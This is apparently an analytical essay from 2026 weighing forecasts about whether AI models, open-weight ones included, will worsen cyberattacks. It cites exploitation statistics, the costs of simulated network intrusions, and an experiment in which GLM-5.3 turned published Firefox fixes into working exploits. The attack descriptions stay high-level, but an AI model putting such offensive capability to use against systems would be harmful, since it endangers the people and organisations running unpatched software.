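*Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) collects predictions from April that a model like Mythos Preview would cause very serious harm if it got out. Rob Wiblin, host of the *80,000 Hours* podcast, said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got the model. Zvi Mowshowitz expected attackers to have new flaws to exploit in essentially all software, and wrote "It would be chaos". Anthropic said more cautiously that the consequences "could be severe".

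Lambert, who writes about open models, treated the release of GLM-5.3 as a test of these predictions. In early October, more than a month after its weights came out, he saw little public evidence that much had changed. He concluded that the world would have been "more or less fine" even if Mythos Preview's weights had leaked in April. He thought a leak would have led to more attacks, but as an acceleration rather than a sudden change in the level of risk.

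The PHP flaws came to light the same month, along with a run of other critical disclosures that people called "Black October". By October 30, Lambert still largely stood by his conclusion but was nervous about it, and he no longer thought "fine" was the right word for anyone who hadn't expected a period of turbulence. He wrote that the chaos had so far affected only companies that run large digital products, though that could change.

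The October episode with the PHP flaws is weaker evidence against Lambert than it seems, because defenders found the flaws with closed models and the episode would probably have happened without GLM-5.3. But a month is a short time for attackers to adopt a new tool and for anyone to notice, which is a problem for Lambert's original argument.

In VulnCheck's report on the first half of 2026, Garrity took a position close to Lambert's first one. He judged the impact of AI-assisted discovery "real but modest" and thought giving defenders access to advanced models was more likely to strengthen software than to help attackers find flaws first. The falling share of flaws that attackers use supports him. New known exploited vulnerabilities equaled 2.7% of new CVEs in the second half of 2023 and 1.4% in the first half of 2026.

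But Garrity's data end before GLM-5.3 came out. He added that the rate of exploitation might rise as capable models became more widely available, and such models have since become easier to get. The figures for the second half of 2026 will therefore be a much better test of his view than the ones he had.

The NCSC also predicted that AI would almost certainly shorten the time between disclosure and exploitation, which it already put at days, and increase the volume of attacks on systems without the latest fixes. VulnCheck's shorter median fits the first prediction. The second is harder to check because catalogs of exploited flaws don't record how many systems each attack reached.

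Before GLM-5.3 existed, Saxe made a more specific forecast in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*. He argued that no single task holds most attackers back, but agents could help them with many tasks at once. He expected more attackers to manage teams of agents, running on private models, that break into a network and spread through it with only occasional supervision. The use of ARTEX in August fits this forecast, but we can't tell from a few known groups how common the practice is.

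The newsletter Venture in Security (2026) makes the broadest claim, that AI has ended security by obscurity. It argues that most weaknesses go unused because attackers can't afford to investigate every company, and that agents are bringing the cost of an investigation close to zero. It predicts that if something is misconfigured, "eventually someone will find it". It offers no data, and because the prediction has no date, it can't be proven wrong. The mechanism is plausible, though, and its two main assumptions, that searching has become nearly free and that attackers will use the extra capacity, can be checked.

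### What a search costs, and who wants more targets

The cost of a search depends heavily on the model and the target. A long run of AISI's simulated network attack cost about $85 with either of two Claude models. Two Chinese open-weight models were cheaper, at an estimated $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, but DeepSeek V4-Pro also got less far. On short tasks that Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 both always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. These simulations have no defenders and don't penalize the agent for setting off an alarm.

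Breaking into a well-defended program costs much more. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested whether GLM-5.3 could attack Firefox using fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped. The model succeeded against all six versions released between September 17 and October 26. Each attack let a web page read files from a visitor's computer and cost about $1,000 in computing. The time limit was 48 hours per attack, and the fastest attack took 12 hours.

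That $1,000 excludes preparation. The team spent more than $100,000 on its Firefox research, including early tests and building a realistic offline copy of the environment. Spread over six versions, that is at least $17,000 each. An attacker might spend less on experiments and could reuse the setup for later versions. A similar effort against Chrome, also costing around $100,000, failed. Searching widely used software is therefore still expensive, though searching a neglected test server may cost almost nothing.

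Mozilla and Google now ship browser updates every week, but an attack that takes 12 hours can be finished between updates. The latest figure for how long organizations take to install fixes is Verizon's median of 43 days. CISA's directive BOD 26-04 recommends fixing the most dangerous flaws in as little as three days. Even a company that does so could be too late if the attacker starts when the fix becomes public.

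Far less is known about how many attackers want more targets than they already have. The closest measure, VulnCheck's count of flaws attacked within a month, is indirect. It stayed steady while disclosures surged. One explanation, offered by Mosk, is that attackers have limited capacity. If so, making flaws easier to find changes little. Lambert points out that in the Firefox attack, a criminal with a working exploit still has to get people to visit the page.

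*Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* implies that if an agent does the skilled work, the hospitals and banks that elite attackers used to overlook become worth attacking, possibly to attackers who never competed for browser flaws. A count of CVEs would miss much of the growth in attacks, because a catalog lists a flaw in an old router only once, however many attacks exploit it.

### Whether findable flaws run out

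Forecasts disagree mainly about how long the danger will last. In April 2026, Schneier on Security set out the case that software will become safer after a difficult period. Anyone who finds a flaw can exploit it, but once a defender fixes it, no attacker can use it again. AI will presumably clear up the obvious flaws first. The rest will be subtle and take a lot of work to find, but defenders can share that work.

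An earlier essay on the site, from October 2025, described four phases in how AI could change the finding and repair of software flaws. AI would first help researchers find flaws, and companies would then turn this into a routine service. Next, automatic search and repair would become part of writing software, and finally organizations would repair the products they use without waiting for the makers. The essay gave no dates and called the phases speculation. Work on the first three has begun, with projects such as Glasswing and Google's automated repairs to Chrome. The fourth has barely started and would raise hard questions about who is liable when a customer's own fix breaks something.

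The opposing argument is that people keep adding flaws and many repairs never reach the machines that need them. *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* describes equipment in banks and hospitals that someone has to drive to and restart by hand. The April essay concedes that some internet-connected devices can't be patched at all, and that the software AI writes for people is generally full of flaws.

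The stock of flaws that current tools can find in a program shrinks when its maker fixes them faster than programmers add them. If programmers add n such flaws each month and the maker fixes a share f of the stock, the stock settles at n/f, where additions equal repairs. A program with 1,000 findable flaws that gains 20 a month and loses 2% stays at 1,000. If agents raise the repaired share to 10%, the stock falls to about 430 after a year and eventually approaches 200. But if agents also write so much code that the program gains 100 flaws a month, the stock stays at 1,000, even though the maker fixes five times as many.

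Stronger models complicate this calculation because they can find flaws that earlier ones missed, so each new model adds to the number of findable flaws even if nobody writes new code. The calculation also covers only the maker's copy of the software. After the maker fixes a flaw, attackers can still exploit it on every device that never gets the update.

Fixing flaws also creates risk during the cleanup, because every published fix shows attackers where to look. In the Firefox experiment, all six versions had a recently published fix that GLM-5.3 could use. A software maker that fixes flaws five times as fast publishes five times as many of these hints, so the patch gap matters most while software is improving.

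The same experiment gives the optimists some support. The attacks on the most recent versions all needed a second, unpublished flaw to get past Firefox's protections, and all used the same one. Mozilla fixed that flaw in its October 27 release, which should make later attacks harder. If such flaws are scarce, removing a few could block many attacks. But one experiment on one browser can't show how scarce they are, and Mosk found that the number of flaws attackers exploited did not measurably fall after the Glasswing firms began their searches.

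### What each side would predict

Neither side has given dates. The predictions below are inferences from the two sides' arguments and assume open-weight models keep improving at about the recent rate.

| What to watch | If findable flaws run down | If new code and old devices keep up the supply |
|---|---|---|
| Serious new flaws in well-maintained programs | Many in 2027, clearly fewer in 2028 | Many in both years, with a jump after each stronger model |
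| Flaws attacked within a month of publication | More in 2027 than in 2026, then a fall in 2028 | A rise in both years |
| Successful attacks in 2028 | Mostly on old devices, or by tricking people | On those, and on up-to-date software too |

The two sides expect nearly the same thing for 2027. Lambert, who expects people to cope, though not smoothly, thinks the rise in discovered flaws will take a long time to level off, so even if the optimists are right, the number might not start to fall by the end of 2028.

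Time to exploit could be a misleading guide to which forecast is right. In the optimistic scenario, the remaining flaws are hard to find and therefore valuable, and Schneier on Security predicts that attackers will either save them for careful use or use them widely before a fix appears. A larger share of the remaining attacks would then be zero-days, so the average time to exploit could become more negative even as the number of attacks fell.

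A rise in the number of published CVEs could mean that defenders are clearing a finite stock of flaws or that programmers are adding new ones. Running one fixed model on successive versions of the same program, with the same budget each time, would distinguish these cases. If the model finds fewer flaws in each version, repairs are outpacing new mistakes in that program.
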